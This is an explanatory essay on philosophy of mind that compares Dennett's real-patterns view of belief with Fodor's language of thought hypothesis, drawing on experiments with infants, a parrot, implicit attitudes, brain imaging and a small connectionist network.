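Dennett's conclusion is easier to defend when applied to people. Nobody knows the exact state of every particle in someone's body, so we can't use the short physical description even if there is one. Predicting that a man will duck when you throw a brick at him takes less information and effort than tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

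### The Martian who predicts everything

Someone with unlimited knowledge and computing power would not need either kind of saving. Dennett had already considered this in *True Believers*, in reply to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything we do from the movements of particles, including which ink marks will report the closing Dow Jones average days later. To them, we are as simple as thermostats. If beliefs exist only for observers who need them to make predictions, we don't have beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

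Dennett replied that the Martians would still be missing a real pattern. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. He could have placed the same order with different movements, or a colleague could have placed it, and the effect on the market would have been much the same. Dennett compared Martians who don't realise this to someone who knows all about one spark plug but doesn't see that many other devices would fit the same socket and do the same job.

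He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human being, who both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to buy a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after working out the car's path in great detail. He has to know, for example, that it will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a crash. The human knew none of this, so the Martian can't understand how she got the answer, and it looks like magic to him.

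Dennett admitted a flaw in this story. Because they are competing, the Martian already treats the human as someone who makes predictions and wants to win. If he can see beliefs and desires in his opponent, he should be able to see them in Mrs Gardner. Dennett suggested that the human might disguise himself as another Martian, but thought it more important that anyone who theorises and communicates must take the intentional stance toward himself and his own kind. The Martians must therefore have the idea of belief, even if they fail to apply it to us.

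The contest shows more than the usefulness of beliefs to people who can't do what the Martian does. The Martian got the right answer without them, but the human's success also needs explaining, especially if he would win such contests day after day. He could do this only if what people say on the telephone is reliably connected with what they do later, despite countless differences in traffic and in how their bodies move. This connection exists whether or not anyone uses it. The Martian could confirm it by working out what would have happened if Mr Gardner had taken another road or bought the wine at another shop. In nearly every case, Mr Gardner would still have arrived with a bottle.

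So the contest is good evidence for an objective regularity, but weaker evidence that the regularity involves belief. From one telephone call, you could make the same prediction using the rule that people usually do what they say they will do. You need beliefs and desires to explain a wider range of cases, such as why Mr Gardner would turn back if he remembered that his boss didn't drink, or telephone again if the car broke down.

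Some philosophers make usefulness part of the test for whether a pattern is real. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, uses what he calls Dennett's Criterion, by which a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. He applies it to a sealed box of fluid. Describing every atom would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers for positions and speeds, whereas a physicist can describe the fluid by how its density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. Wallace counts the fluid as real because, in practice, nobody could study the large-scale behaviour of such systems without the theory of fluids. This fits the way physicists talk. But "in practice" refers to physicists like us, so the Martian's challenge still applies unless the usefulness rests on some fact that doesn't depend on us. Compressibility is a good candidate, since a Martian who counted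 the bits would get the same answer.

### From dots to beliefs

To apply the test to belief, you have to decide what the data are. Dennett looked for the pattern in observable behaviour. Suppose you record whether the woman who keeps milk in her fridge goes to the fridge or the shop on each of 200 occasions when she wants some. If she goes to each about half the time, in no obvious order, you need about 200 bits to list her choices.

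Now suppose you also know what she last saw in the fridge each time. If she saw milk, you attribute to her the belief that there is milk there and predict that she will go to the fridge. If she saw an empty carton, you predict that she will go to the shop. If you are right 95% of the time, you can list the exceptions in about 57 bits. This saves over 140 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule. You also don't have to list her beliefs, because you can work them out from what she has seen.

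A behaviourist could compress this record just as much without mentioning belief, by saying that she goes to the fridge if she last saw milk there. But she might also find out about the milk from her husband, a shopping receipt or a note on the door. She might then put a carton on her shopping list, offer a visitor white coffee or tell her son to help himself. If there were ten ways for her to find out and ten things she might do as a result, linking each way to each action would take 100 rules. Describing her as having a belief about the milk would take only 20, ten for how she comes to have it and ten for what she does when she has it. Her brain need not be organised in the same way as this shorter description.

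The noise is whatever the description gets wrong or leaves out. Sometimes the woman will forget that she finished the milk last night and go to the fridge anyway. She may also open it with her left hand, which you couldn't have predicted from her beliefs and desires. In Dennett's frames, noise meant only mistakes, because the rule for the bars gave every dot a colour. The intentional stance leaves most details of behaviour open, and those details count as noise too. McAllister stresses that noise is just what remains when you subtract the pattern from the data, and need not be an error. A neurologist, for example, might be very interested in which hand the woman used.

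If your data were the positions of all the particles in the woman's body, knowing what she believed would help you predict roughly where they would be in a minute, but you would still have to list almost everything else about them. Knowing her beliefs seems to shorten the description much more when the data are actions, such as offering a visitor coffee. A critic could object that you put the pattern there yourself when you sorted her movements by purpose. This is a fair complaint about some records of behaviour, but not about the 200 trips for milk, because a camera could record whether she went to the fridge or the shop, and you would still have to predict which.

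Dennett's lectern is a harder case for the 1991 test. If you recorded its position every second for a year, "it wants to stay where it is" would be a much shorter description than the full list, so it would pass. But "it doesn't move" is shorter still and predicts just as well. The test therefore shows that the lectern's behaviour has a pattern, but not that the pattern involves wanting anything. To show that it does, you would have to compare the description with others that leave out desires, as you can with the woman and her milk. Others have since proposed stricter tests, including Millhouse in *Really Real Patterns* (2022). But even a description that passes a stricter test may not reveal how the pattern arose, since Dennett also printed frames with very similar bars by a completely different process.

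## Do people have inner states that match their beliefs?

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the intentional stance lets us predict what people do because their beliefs and desires are states inside them that cause their behaviour. On this account, the pattern in someone's behaviour comes from a matching pattern in the brain. Dennett called Fodor's view "industrial-strength Realism", in contrast to his own "mild realism".

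Fodor's version of the language of thought hypothesis consists of two claims:

- Believing something is having an inner sentence with that meaning and using it in the way that is characteristic of belief.
- Thinking is a process in which some inner sentences cause others.

An inner sentence is a physical structure in the brain whose parts stand for things, as words do, and whose meaning depends on those parts and their arrangement. It need not be in English or any other spoken language, so babies and cats could have inner sentences too. Philosophers often picture these sentences as being in a "belief box" or a "desire box". If IT IS RAINING is in a farmer's belief box, she thinks it is raining. If it is in her desire box, she wants it to rain. The boxes represent two ways of using a sentence and need not be separate places in the brain.

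### From rain to a cancelled match

Suppose Anna is due to play cricket and believes that if it rains, the match is off. On Fodor's account, what happens inside her when she looks out of the window would go roughly like this:

1. Her belief box already contains IF IT RAINS, THE MATCH IS OFF.
2. She sees rain, which adds IT RAINS to the box.
3. The two sentences trigger a mechanism that responds to any pair with the forms IF X, Y and X.
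4. The mechanism adds the remaining part, Y, which here is THE MATCH IS OFF.
5. The new sentence combines with Anna's desire to avoid a wasted journey, and she stays at home.

The mechanism responds only to the form of the sentences, as a vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight. It would work the same way on sentences about bus fares or dinosaurs. Yet whenever the two sentences it starts with are true, the one it adds is also true. A purely physical process can therefore preserve truth, as good reasoning requires. Computers work this way, and Fodor took them as his model.

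Form also helps to explain how sensible people can hold conflicting beliefs. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly and that Clark Kent can't, because she doesn't know they are the same man. In a commentary on *The best game in town* by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), a defence of the language of thought, the philosopher Louise Antony suggests that Lois has two inner names for him. A mechanism that compares only forms would not detect a conflict between SUPERMAN CAN FLY and CLARK KENT CANNOT FLY. If Lois fell off a roof, she would shout for Superman, not Clark, although both names refer to the man who could save her.

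### Would success otherwise be a coincidence?

In the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor imagines that a stranger telephones him in New York and invites him to lecture in Arizona the following week. Fodor accepts and says which flight he will be on. The stranger can now predict where Fodor will be several days later, and will probably be right. Fodor thought the best explanation for such successes was that our everyday psychology is largely true. It describes beliefs and desires as causing one another and causing actions. If nothing in the brain worked this way, he argued, our predictions would succeed only by coincidence.

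Good design can make behaviour fit the beliefs we attribute even without matching inner states, so the fit need not be a coincidence. A bimetal thermostat stores no temperature reading, but it does what we predict from its "belief" about the temperature because engineers designed it to keep the room warm. Evolution and learning could similarly have produced a person whose behaviour fits our descriptions but whose brain works differently.

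Fodor's argument is stronger when applied to a train of thought. Once Anna realises that the match is off, she may think that she won't need the car, that her brother could borrow it, and that he could therefore visit their mother, all before she does anything. She has probably never had this series of thoughts before, so nobody can have trained her to produce it, yet each thought gives her a reason for the next. It is hard to see how this could happen unless something in her brain corresponded to each step and helped to cause the next.

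Even so, those states would not have to resemble sentences. A panel could have one light for "it is raining" and another for "the match is off", with a wire that turns on the second light whenever the first is lit. The lights would match Anna's beliefs, and one would turn on the other, but neither would have any parts. The coincidence argument therefore supports separate inner states for beliefs, but it does not show that those states have a structure.

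It also doesn't support the claim that every belief we could attribute has its own inner state. Anna presumably believes that nobody has played cricket on Saturn, but this belief may never have affected anything she thought or did. Fodor required an inner sentence only for beliefs that help cause something, so his view is easier to defend than the claim that every, or nearly every, belief has its own brain state.

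### New thoughts from old parts

Fodor's other main arguments concern the range of things people can think. One of them is productivity, our ability to have an apparently unlimited number of new thoughts. Suppose you know of 1,000 people and 100 ways in which one person can be related to another, such as loving them or owing them money. The number of thoughts you could have of the form "Mary loves John" is:

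1,000 × 999 × 100 = 99.9 million

If you can also wonder whether any of those 1,000 people believes each of these things, you can have nearly 100 billion more thoughts. A brain that needed a separate, ready-made state for each thought would run out of neurons. A brain that could combine parts would need only 1,100 parts for the people and relations, one more for "believes", and some rules for combining them. Nobody will ever have more than a tiny fraction of these thoughts, but almost any of them could come up in conversation, and you would understand it at once.

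The other argument is from systematicity, which Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn set out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We should expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts in different roles. If each thought were a single state with no parts, a mind could easily have one without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the argument against theories on which thinking takes place in networks of simple connected units with no sentence-like structure.

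Maps, like sentences, have reusable parts. A map that can show a church north of a pub can also show the pub north of the church. So Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that a system can build complex representations from simple ones without being a language of thought. They still regard productivity and systematicity as good evidence for one, especially when a system can combine its parts without restriction.

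Dennett gave a more cautious argument in *True Believers*. When engineers design machines to cope with more varied situations, the machines' internal complexity tends to grow out of control, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. Suppose a machine has 100 on-off sensors, and its designers specify a separate response to every combination. Adding ten more sensors would multiply the number of responses they must specify by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Yet the brain is compact and fast, and it keeps learning new words, theories and skills almost without limit. Dennett concluded that it must use some economical system of representation that it can extend indefinitely, and the only such system we know is human language.

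He summed up the case for a language of thought as "what else could it be?" He thought this was reason enough for scientists to pursue the hypothesis, but added in a note that every model of a language of thought proposed by then also suffered from combinatorial explosion in one way or another. If so, combinatorial explosion, which was supposed to favour the hypothesis, was also a problem for it.

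The four arguments support different parts of Fodor's view:

| Argument | Does it support reusable inner parts? | Does it support a separate inner state for each belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | No, states without parts would do | Yes, for beliefs that help to cause thoughts or actions |
| Productivity | Yes | No |
| Systematicity | Yes | No |
| Combinatorial explosion | Yes, or some equally economical system | No |

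Productivity and combinatorial explosion are even reasons to doubt that people store every belief separately, because a system that can build a sentence when it needs one doesn't have to store it.

### Six signs of a language of thought

Fodor used to call the language of thought the only game in town. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim only that it is the best one, and they rest their case on experiments. They accept that the mind also uses images, maps, associations and other kinds of representation. To find out where it uses something more like sentences, they look for six properties:

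1. Separate parts. You can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
2. Independent roles. "John" is the same part in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", although its role changes.
3. Predication. Some parts describe what others refer to, so that the whole is true or false, as in "Mary is tall".
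4. Logical operators. There are parts that mean "not", "and", "or" and "if".
5. Use in inference. The system can draw conclusions from the representation automatically, without relying on a spoken language.
6. Abstract content. A part can stand for bottles in general, without representing any particular shape or colour.

A language of thought need not have all six properties, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues predict that a system with some of them is more likely to have the others. They made the test harder by concentrating on vision, infants, animals and snap judgements, where sentences seem least likely to be involved.

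In vision, their main example is the object file, a temporary record of a particular thing that helps us track it as it moves or changes. People may forget what colour a book was but remember whether it was open, or remember the colours of two objects but swap them. This suggests that the record has separate parts. If people see a picture of an apple on a moving object, they respond faster when the word "apple" later appears on the same object. The picture and the word look nothing alike, so the record seems to contain something as abstract as the concept APPLE. Related pairs such as bread and butter don't have this effect, so it isn't just a matter of one idea calling up another.

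If we stored an object's features as a single unit, as vision researchers once thought, people should have forgotten them all together. The philosopher Ned Block objects that the experiments are evidence about visual working memory, where we briefly hold what we have just seen, and not about perception itself, which he considers image-like. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues disagree, but point out that even if he is right, the experiments still support sentence-like records in visual working memory. Finding them there would be more useful for the question of belief than finding them in perception.

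### Four cups and two rewards

Logical operators such as "or" and "not" are easiest to test with hidden food or stickers. In the simplest task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and then shows that one cup is empty. Two-year-old children and many kinds of animals go straight to the other cup. They might be reasoning that the reward is in cup A or cup B, and that it is not in A, so it must be in B. But Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey pointed out that they might instead have two unconnected thoughts, that the reward may be in A and that it may be in B. When A turns out to be empty, only the second thought is left. A child or an animal could therefore pass this test without using "or" or "not".

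To tell these possibilities apart, Mody and Carey (2016) used four cups and two rewards. They hid one reward in cup A or B and the other in C or D, then showed that A was empty. The second reward might be in either C or D, but the first must be in B, so B is the best choice. How often someone chooses it depends on how they think:

| Way of thinking | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|
| Concludes that the reward must be in B because it is not in A | 100% |
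| Thinks of B, C and D as three places where there may be a reward | 33% |
| Imagines one location for each reward and treats it as a fact | 50% |

Children aged two and a half failed this task, three-year-olds passed, and five-year-olds passed more reliably. An African grey parrot called Griffin did better than the five-year-olds on a modified version, choosing the cup with the cashew on nearly every trial. Olive baboons succeeded less often than Griffin.

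Carey doubts that the younger children and the baboons were using "or" and "not". In her commentary, she proposes that they imagine one location for each reward, which would explain why they choose the certain cup about half the time. In *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) reply that the tasks may demand too much memory. They cite an easier test with transparent gumball machines, in which three-year-olds chose, about 90% of the time, the machine certain to give them what they wanted. Griffin's results are also hard to explain if Carey's proposal is right.

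The experiment is good evidence that Griffin uses logical operators such as "or" and "not", but it doesn't show that he has a mental sentence about each cup. He could instead attach a "not" to a mental picture of a cashew in cup A.

### Ibbonif and the purple pentagon

Another experiment comes closer to belief. Psychologists have often explained people's quick, automatic likes and dislikes as associations, which form when two things repeatedly occur together. Benedek Kurdi and Yarrow Dunham (2021) tested this explanation using invented characters. For example, participants read that if they saw a green circle, they could conclude that Ibbonif was trustworthy, and if they saw a purple pentagon, that he was malicious. They then saw one of the shapes.

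Kurdi and Dunham measured people's automatic attitudes toward Ibbonif with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how fast people sort names together with pleasant or unpleasant words. The attitudes depended on which shape had appeared. After a purple pentagon, people were negative about Ibbonif and his group. If they had only formed associations, they should have felt neutral about him, since his name had appeared with both a good word and a bad one. When people read only that a purple pentagon would mean he was malicious, and no shape followed, they formed no particular attitude.

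In another version, the shape that appeared was not the one in the rule, so nothing followed about Ibbonif. A separate question identified people prone to a related logical mistake. Their automatic attitudes changed as if the conclusion did follow, while the attitudes of people who avoided the mistake stayed the same. A simple association could not easily produce this difference. In a related study from 2017, one statement about a group affected attitudes more than 37 pairings of the group with pleasant or unpleasant things, and adding the pairings to the statement had no detectable further effect.

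These results show that automatic attitudes can depend on the logic of what people have read. They are less conclusive about inner sentences, because the participants were reading English and may have used language to work out the conclusion, then come to like or dislike Ibbonif as a result. The test measured only whether they felt positive or negative about him, which is much less specific than a belief that he is malicious.

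The psychologist Gary Lupyan raises a different doubt by asking why people find rule-based reasoning so hard if logical operators underlie so much of our thinking. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answer that many errors come from how the mind stores and updates beliefs, not from the form of those beliefs. They also cite evidence that people respond to logic without trying to. People take longer to reject "penguins fly" as false after reading "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds", which imply it, than after reading premises that don't.

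### Could something else have the same properties?

The philosophers Nuhu Osman Attah and Edouard Machery raise the most general objection. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind uses many kinds of representation, and that kinds other than a language of thought can have some of the six properties. Finding those properties therefore doesn't show that a language of thought produced them.

The strength of this objection depends on how common the properties are in systems without a language of thought. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system uses a language of thought, and that such systems show the properties 90% of the time. If other systems show them only 10% of the time, finding them should raise your estimate to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If other systems show them 60% of the time, it should rise only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Nobody knows the real figures.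 Attah and Machery think the properties are fairly common, since some artificial neural networks have several of them at once.

They also count only three of the six properties in the research on automatic attitudes and four in the research on object files. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the properties cluster, though researchers have not yet looked for all six in every case. In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues admit that they don't know whether the properties make something a language of thought or are only symptoms of a deeper cause.

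A similar problem affects computer models of learning. In one study, people learned invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models with "and", "or", "not" and "if" built in matched people's learning better than models that only compared examples, and models that could also express "all" and "some" did better still. Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues object that such a model may describe what people work out (Marr's computational level) without describing the steps they use (his algorithmic level). They point out that a neural network can learn to favour the same answers without containing any such symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that the models are not decisive.

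### Who did what to whom

Brain imaging is a more direct way to look for structure. For *An Architecture for Encoding Sentence Meaning in Left Mid-Superior Temporal Cortex* (2015), Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene scanned people while they read pairs of sentences such as "the baby kicked the grandfather" and "the grandfather kicked the baby". Both sentences contain the same words, so a brain area that registered only which words were present would respond the same way to each. In part of the left temporal lobe, above the ear, the pattern of activity differed according to who had done what to whom. This pattern also helped predict the response of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, which suggests that other parts of the brain were using the information.

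In a second experiment, Frankland and Greene found two neighbouring brain areas where activity in one carried information about who had performed the action, and activity in the other about who it was done to. They compared these areas to the registers of a computer, which hold whatever value a program is currently using. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would lead us to expect, because the same person can fill either role.

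But the experiment is evidence about understanding a sentence, which doesn't require believing it. Readers must work out who is supposed to have kicked whom in "the baby kicked the grandfather" whether they think the sentence is true or false. The experiment is also about a thought during the few seconds when someone is reading, whereas most beliefs last for months or years, usually while the person is thinking about something else.

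### From structured thoughts to beliefs

Object files are further from belief. They may last only a few seconds, and what we see can differ from what we believe. A straight stick in a glass of water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. So even if vision uses inner sentences, having one is not the same as having a belief. Anna's belief about the match can combine with almost any of her desires, whether she wants to play, to avoid her captain or to borrow her brother's raincoat. Research on object files has not shown that they can combine with desires this widely.

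The parrot's thoughts about the cups are better candidates, since they combine with his desire for a cashew. The attitudes towards Ibbonif are better still in one respect, because they came from reasoning and affected a task in which nobody asked people to reason. But neither experiment identified a particular state and followed it from one use to another. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think beliefs are inner representations, and say that some of the strongest evidence for a language of thought is still how well it explains belief. That evidence consists largely of arguments like Fodor's and cases like Lois Lane's. Their experiments don't replace those arguments, but make them more plausible by showing that brains probably use structured representations.

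Someone can also have structured representations and many beliefs without a separate state for each belief. If you have a mental map of ten landmarks in your town, you can use it to work out which of any two is further north. The ten marks on the map give you 45 beliefs, one for each pair. If you learn that the station is further south than you thought, you move only one mark, and several beliefs change together.

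Research on memory suggests that some inner maps match our descriptions even less closely. In a commentary on Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz discusses place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular location. A 2022 study found that some of these cells fire most when the rat faces its goal and less as it turns away, and that the pattern shifts when the goal moves, so the map they form is not as neutral as researchers had thought. From the intentional stance, we would say the rat has a belief about where it is and a separate desire to be somewhere else, but the activity of one of these cells depends on both where the rat is and where it wants to be.

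## Could belief-like order arise without belief-like parts?

If a rat's place cells mix its beliefs with its desires, its sensible route may not come from separate belief and desire states. Similarly, Dennett suggested in *Real Patterns* that the order we see in people's behaviour could be the combined effect of very many small processes, none of which matches a belief we attribute to them.

Suppose a shopper who wants milk has to choose between two aisles. In her brain, 101 small processes each push her towards the right aisle 60% of the time, and she goes where most of them push her. One might respond to the cold air from the fridges, another to a turn she half remembers. If their errors are independent, she will choose correctly about 98% of the time. We would say she knows where the milk is, even though none of the processes is a belief about milk.

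Dennett appealed to selection and learning to explain why the processes are right more often than wrong. A planet moves regularly without working anything out, while a new clerk follows the office rules by looking them up. Birds' wings are a third case. They conform to the principles of aerodynamics because birds with badly shaped wings left fewer young, yet no bird contains a statement of those principles. Dennett thought a brain could similarly come to obey, gradually and without writing it down, a rule of thought that a good designer would choose.

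Anna believes that rain means no cricket. If she saw rain and still set out with her bat, she would waste her afternoon, and after enough wasted afternoons learning might remove whatever made her go. Fodor's account also allows for unwritten rules, since the mechanism that draws Anna's conclusion can be built in. But his account requires separate inner sentences for the mechanism to work on, and Dennett thought we might not have those either.

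He took support from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who discussed Aristotle's practical syllogism in *Intention* (1957). A practical syllogism goes from something you want, through a fact about how to get it, to an action. You want to stay dry, an umbrella will keep you dry, so you take the umbrella. Anscombe thought it would generally be absurd to read this as a description of what goes on in someone's mind. She found it interesting because "it describes an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions". Most people who pick up an umbrella would agree that they went through no such steps. This shows that we can recognise the order without assuming the steps, though it doesn't refute Fodor, whose steps could be unconscious.

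### Two ways to make a bar code

Dennett illustrated the difference with two sets of frames. For the frames with black bars and wrong dots, his program started with a perfect bar code and added noise. The other set started as a blur, with black dots clustered around five evenly spaced lines and thinning out further from each line. A program then repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority.

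If 70% of the dots in a column are black, the chance that most of any three will be black is:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

So the dark columns get darker. By the same calculation, where only 30% are black, the chance of black is about 22%, so the pale columns get paler. After enough rounds, you see bars with hard edges, although no instruction in the program refers to a bar or an edge.

On Fodor's account, people are like the perfect bar code with noise added. Their beliefs and desires interact in an orderly way inside them, but slips of attention or memory partly hide that order from us. Dennett argued that a sharpened blur could look much the same from outside.

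The two sets of frames do differ on close inspection. If a program starts with perfect bars, the edges almost always fall at exactly every tenth dot. Sharpening a blur more often puts them a dot too far to the left or right. With 10% noise on a perfect bar code, a given column has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of having at least six of its ten dots wrong. In a blur, the columns near an edge start out almost evenly mixed, so either colour could end up in the majority.

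The equivalent evidence about people would be cases where their behaviour departs from the beliefs we attribute to them. Suppose a woman lends her neighbour her house keys but counts her change when he shops for her. If she had a clear inner belief that he was honest, plus some noise, we would expect her to trust him nearly everywhere, with occasional lapses. If there were no clear belief behind her trust, we would expect it to differ consistently between kinds of situation, mostly in doubtful cases. But Fodor could explain those differences too, by attributing two more specific beliefs to her, one about keys and one about money, so behaviour of this kind will rarely show which account is right.

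How long people take and what mistakes they make can be more revealing. In *A Cure for the Common Code?*, an essay on Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett mentions two ways to divide 67 by 12: do long division, or keep subtracting 12 and count the subtractions. Both give 5 with 7 left over. But 670 divided by 12 takes 55 subtractions and only a little more long division, so someone who subtracts should slow down far more. Researchers can use such differences to choose between two procedures they have already described, but it is harder to use them to show that there is no inner procedure of the expected kind.

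Dennett added that even if we knew which process had produced a set of bars, "bar code" might still be the sensible way to describe them.

### The chess program that liked its queen

Dennett's best-known example, from the same essay, is a chess-program designer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented many things explicitly, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

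Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, worked out several ways a chess program could bring its queen out early without explicitly representing that goal. In one, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no good move for the others. Its programmer was thinking mainly of the middle and end of the game, so they made the program score aggressive moves highly. Few moves are aggressive at the start, so the program keeps rejecting moves by the other pieces and reaching the queen.

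The cause may instead lie partly outside the program. It might try to control the centre of the board with weak tactics. Good opponents respond by threatening its knights, and it can protect them only by bringing out the queen. Cummins compared this to directions to his house that consist of left and right turns and a blue Chevrolet. They lead you to one particular house, but you can't work out which from the directions alone.

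Someone who knew only that the queen came out early would make the same prediction in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, you could lower the value the program assigns to aggression, or have it play opponents who don't attack its knights.

Cummins denied that the program believes it should move its queen early. Even if it contained an instruction to do so, he argued, it would only be carrying out the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when you pull it. A belief can serve as a premise in reasoning, and evidence can count for or against it. The program also does poorly on Dennett's test for belief, which is prediction, because the supposed belief predicts only one habit. A person who thought queens should come out early might also recommend it to a friend, or give it up after losing ten games that way.

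The example is also a weaker objection to Fodor than it looks. The program explicitly represents where the pieces are and uses those representations to choose its moves. Fodor required an inner sentence only for beliefs that help to cause something, and the program never uses a thought about getting the queen out early in its calculations. So the example shows that a description can predict behavior without matching any part inside the program, but not that a chess player could do without belief-like parts.

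### A network that learned about dogs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, went further and built a system in which nothing they would call a belief had its own separate part. It was an artificial neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. Each unit sends a number to every unit in the next layer. Each connection multiplies that number by its own weight, and the receiving unit adds up the results and a fixed number of its own, called a bias. The network stored everything it learned in 73 numbers, the 68 connection weights and five biases.

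Ramsey and his co-authors wrote each sentence as 16 digits, eight for an animal and eight for a feature. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". After each attempt, a standard procedure compared the output with the right answer (1 for true, 0 for false) and adjusted the weights and biases slightly to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some new sentences correctly, such as "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

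The network has no weight or unit you could remove to delete only the information that dogs have fur. The first two digits are 1 for dogs, cats and fish, so the weights on those two inputs affect all 16 answers. The last two animal digits are 1 only for dogs, but their weights affect all six sentences about dogs.

Ramsey and his co-authors then trained another network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights and biases differed from the original's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra sentence. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because two networks trained on identical sentences usually end up with different weights if they start from different random ones. A better test would have been to teach the original network the new sentence and see how much changed. But one network is enough to show the main point, which is that each weight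 helps encode many sentences.

### If our memory worked like that

From this example, Ramsey and colleagues argued for a conditional conclusion:

1. When we explain people by their beliefs, we assume that each belief is a separate state with its own meaning, which can cause an action or another belief on one occasion and play no part on another.
2. Networks like theirs have no such states.
3. So if the best account of human memory turns out to be a network of this kind, nothing in us will be what we meant by a belief.
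4. In that case, beliefs don't exist.

They supported the opening premise with examples. When Henry wakes from a nap, he may have forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either fact would show him that the butler is lying, and we assume that the question of which one he used has an answer. For the network, that question makes no sense, because the same weights carry information about both facts.

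The final step also needs defending, since a new theory often corrects our idea of something without showing that it doesn't exist. Copernicus changed astronomers' beliefs about the planets, but nobody concludes that Ptolemy's planets never existed. Chemists did conclude that there was no phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. Ramsey and his co-authors admitted that no rule separates these cases, and that we have to judge how different a new theory must be before we conclude that the thing the old one described doesn't exist.

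Ramsey and his co-authors did not claim that human memory is such a network, only that if it is, there are no beliefs. Critics doubted that such a network could ever learn thousands of facts, or pick up a single new fact without lengthy retraining. Far larger networks have since removed the doubt about size, but both doubts concern whether memory could be such a network, so the conditional could be true even if the critics were right. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs can accept the conditional and conclude that our memory doesn't work like that. Ramsey and his co-authors expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the conditional for this reason.

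The British philosopher Andy Clark replied that they had described the network at the wrong level. If you record the hidden units' activity for each input and group similar patterns, you may find an order that you can't see in the weights. In NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, this method separated vowels from consonants. Networks with quite different weights can produce similar groups, so two networks that both "know" about dogs may have something in common after all.

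Clark's reply deals well with the claim that such networks share nothing we could describe, but less well with the claim about separate beliefs. When "Dogs have fur" went into the network, the hidden units took the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. They kept that pattern only while the input was there, and the network can have only one pattern at a time. But you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things, mostly without thinking about them. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, but the same weights produce all its other tendencies, so we still can't say which tendency Clouseau used.

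### What belief talk commits us to

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that we treat beliefs as separate inner causes, but denies that this commits us to any view of how the brain produces them. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as one thing with one effect, although the molecules that make it up may not form a significant unit in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could cause an action even if it were spread across a whole network. She cites a very simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, that can gain or lose a single representation although no one part holds it.

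Her evidence that belief talk demands so little comes partly from children. By six or seven they are good at working out what other people believe and want, and nothing suggests that they have any opinion about how brains are organised. Adults also largely agree about who believes what without knowing what beliefs are made of, and for most everyday purposes it wouldn't matter if beliefs were immaterial.

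This shows that you can use the idea of belief without a theory of the brain, but it doesn't rule out that a discovery about the brain could prove you wrong. A child can talk about gold without knowing any chemistry, and a chemist can still discover that the child's ring isn't gold. Clouseau is also a harder case for Egan than Henry is. If his belief about the hotel is what made him suspect the butler, some fact about his brain has to make that true. We couldn't find that fact just by removing the belief and seeing whether he still suspected the butler, because his belief about the train would still lead him to.

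The philosopher Radu Bogdan also denies that everyday psychology assumes a particular design for the mind. He regards it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, not as a theory of the mind at all. If he is right, the argument from networks has no theory to refute.

Egan, who is not defending Dennett's position, imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and produce its speech by remote control. The intentional stance would predict the robot's behavior very well, but its own inner states don't cause that behavior, so in her view it need not have any beliefs. She points out that courts reason similarly. If someone killed a man while under a hypnotist's complete control, a court would be more likely to blame the hypnotist.

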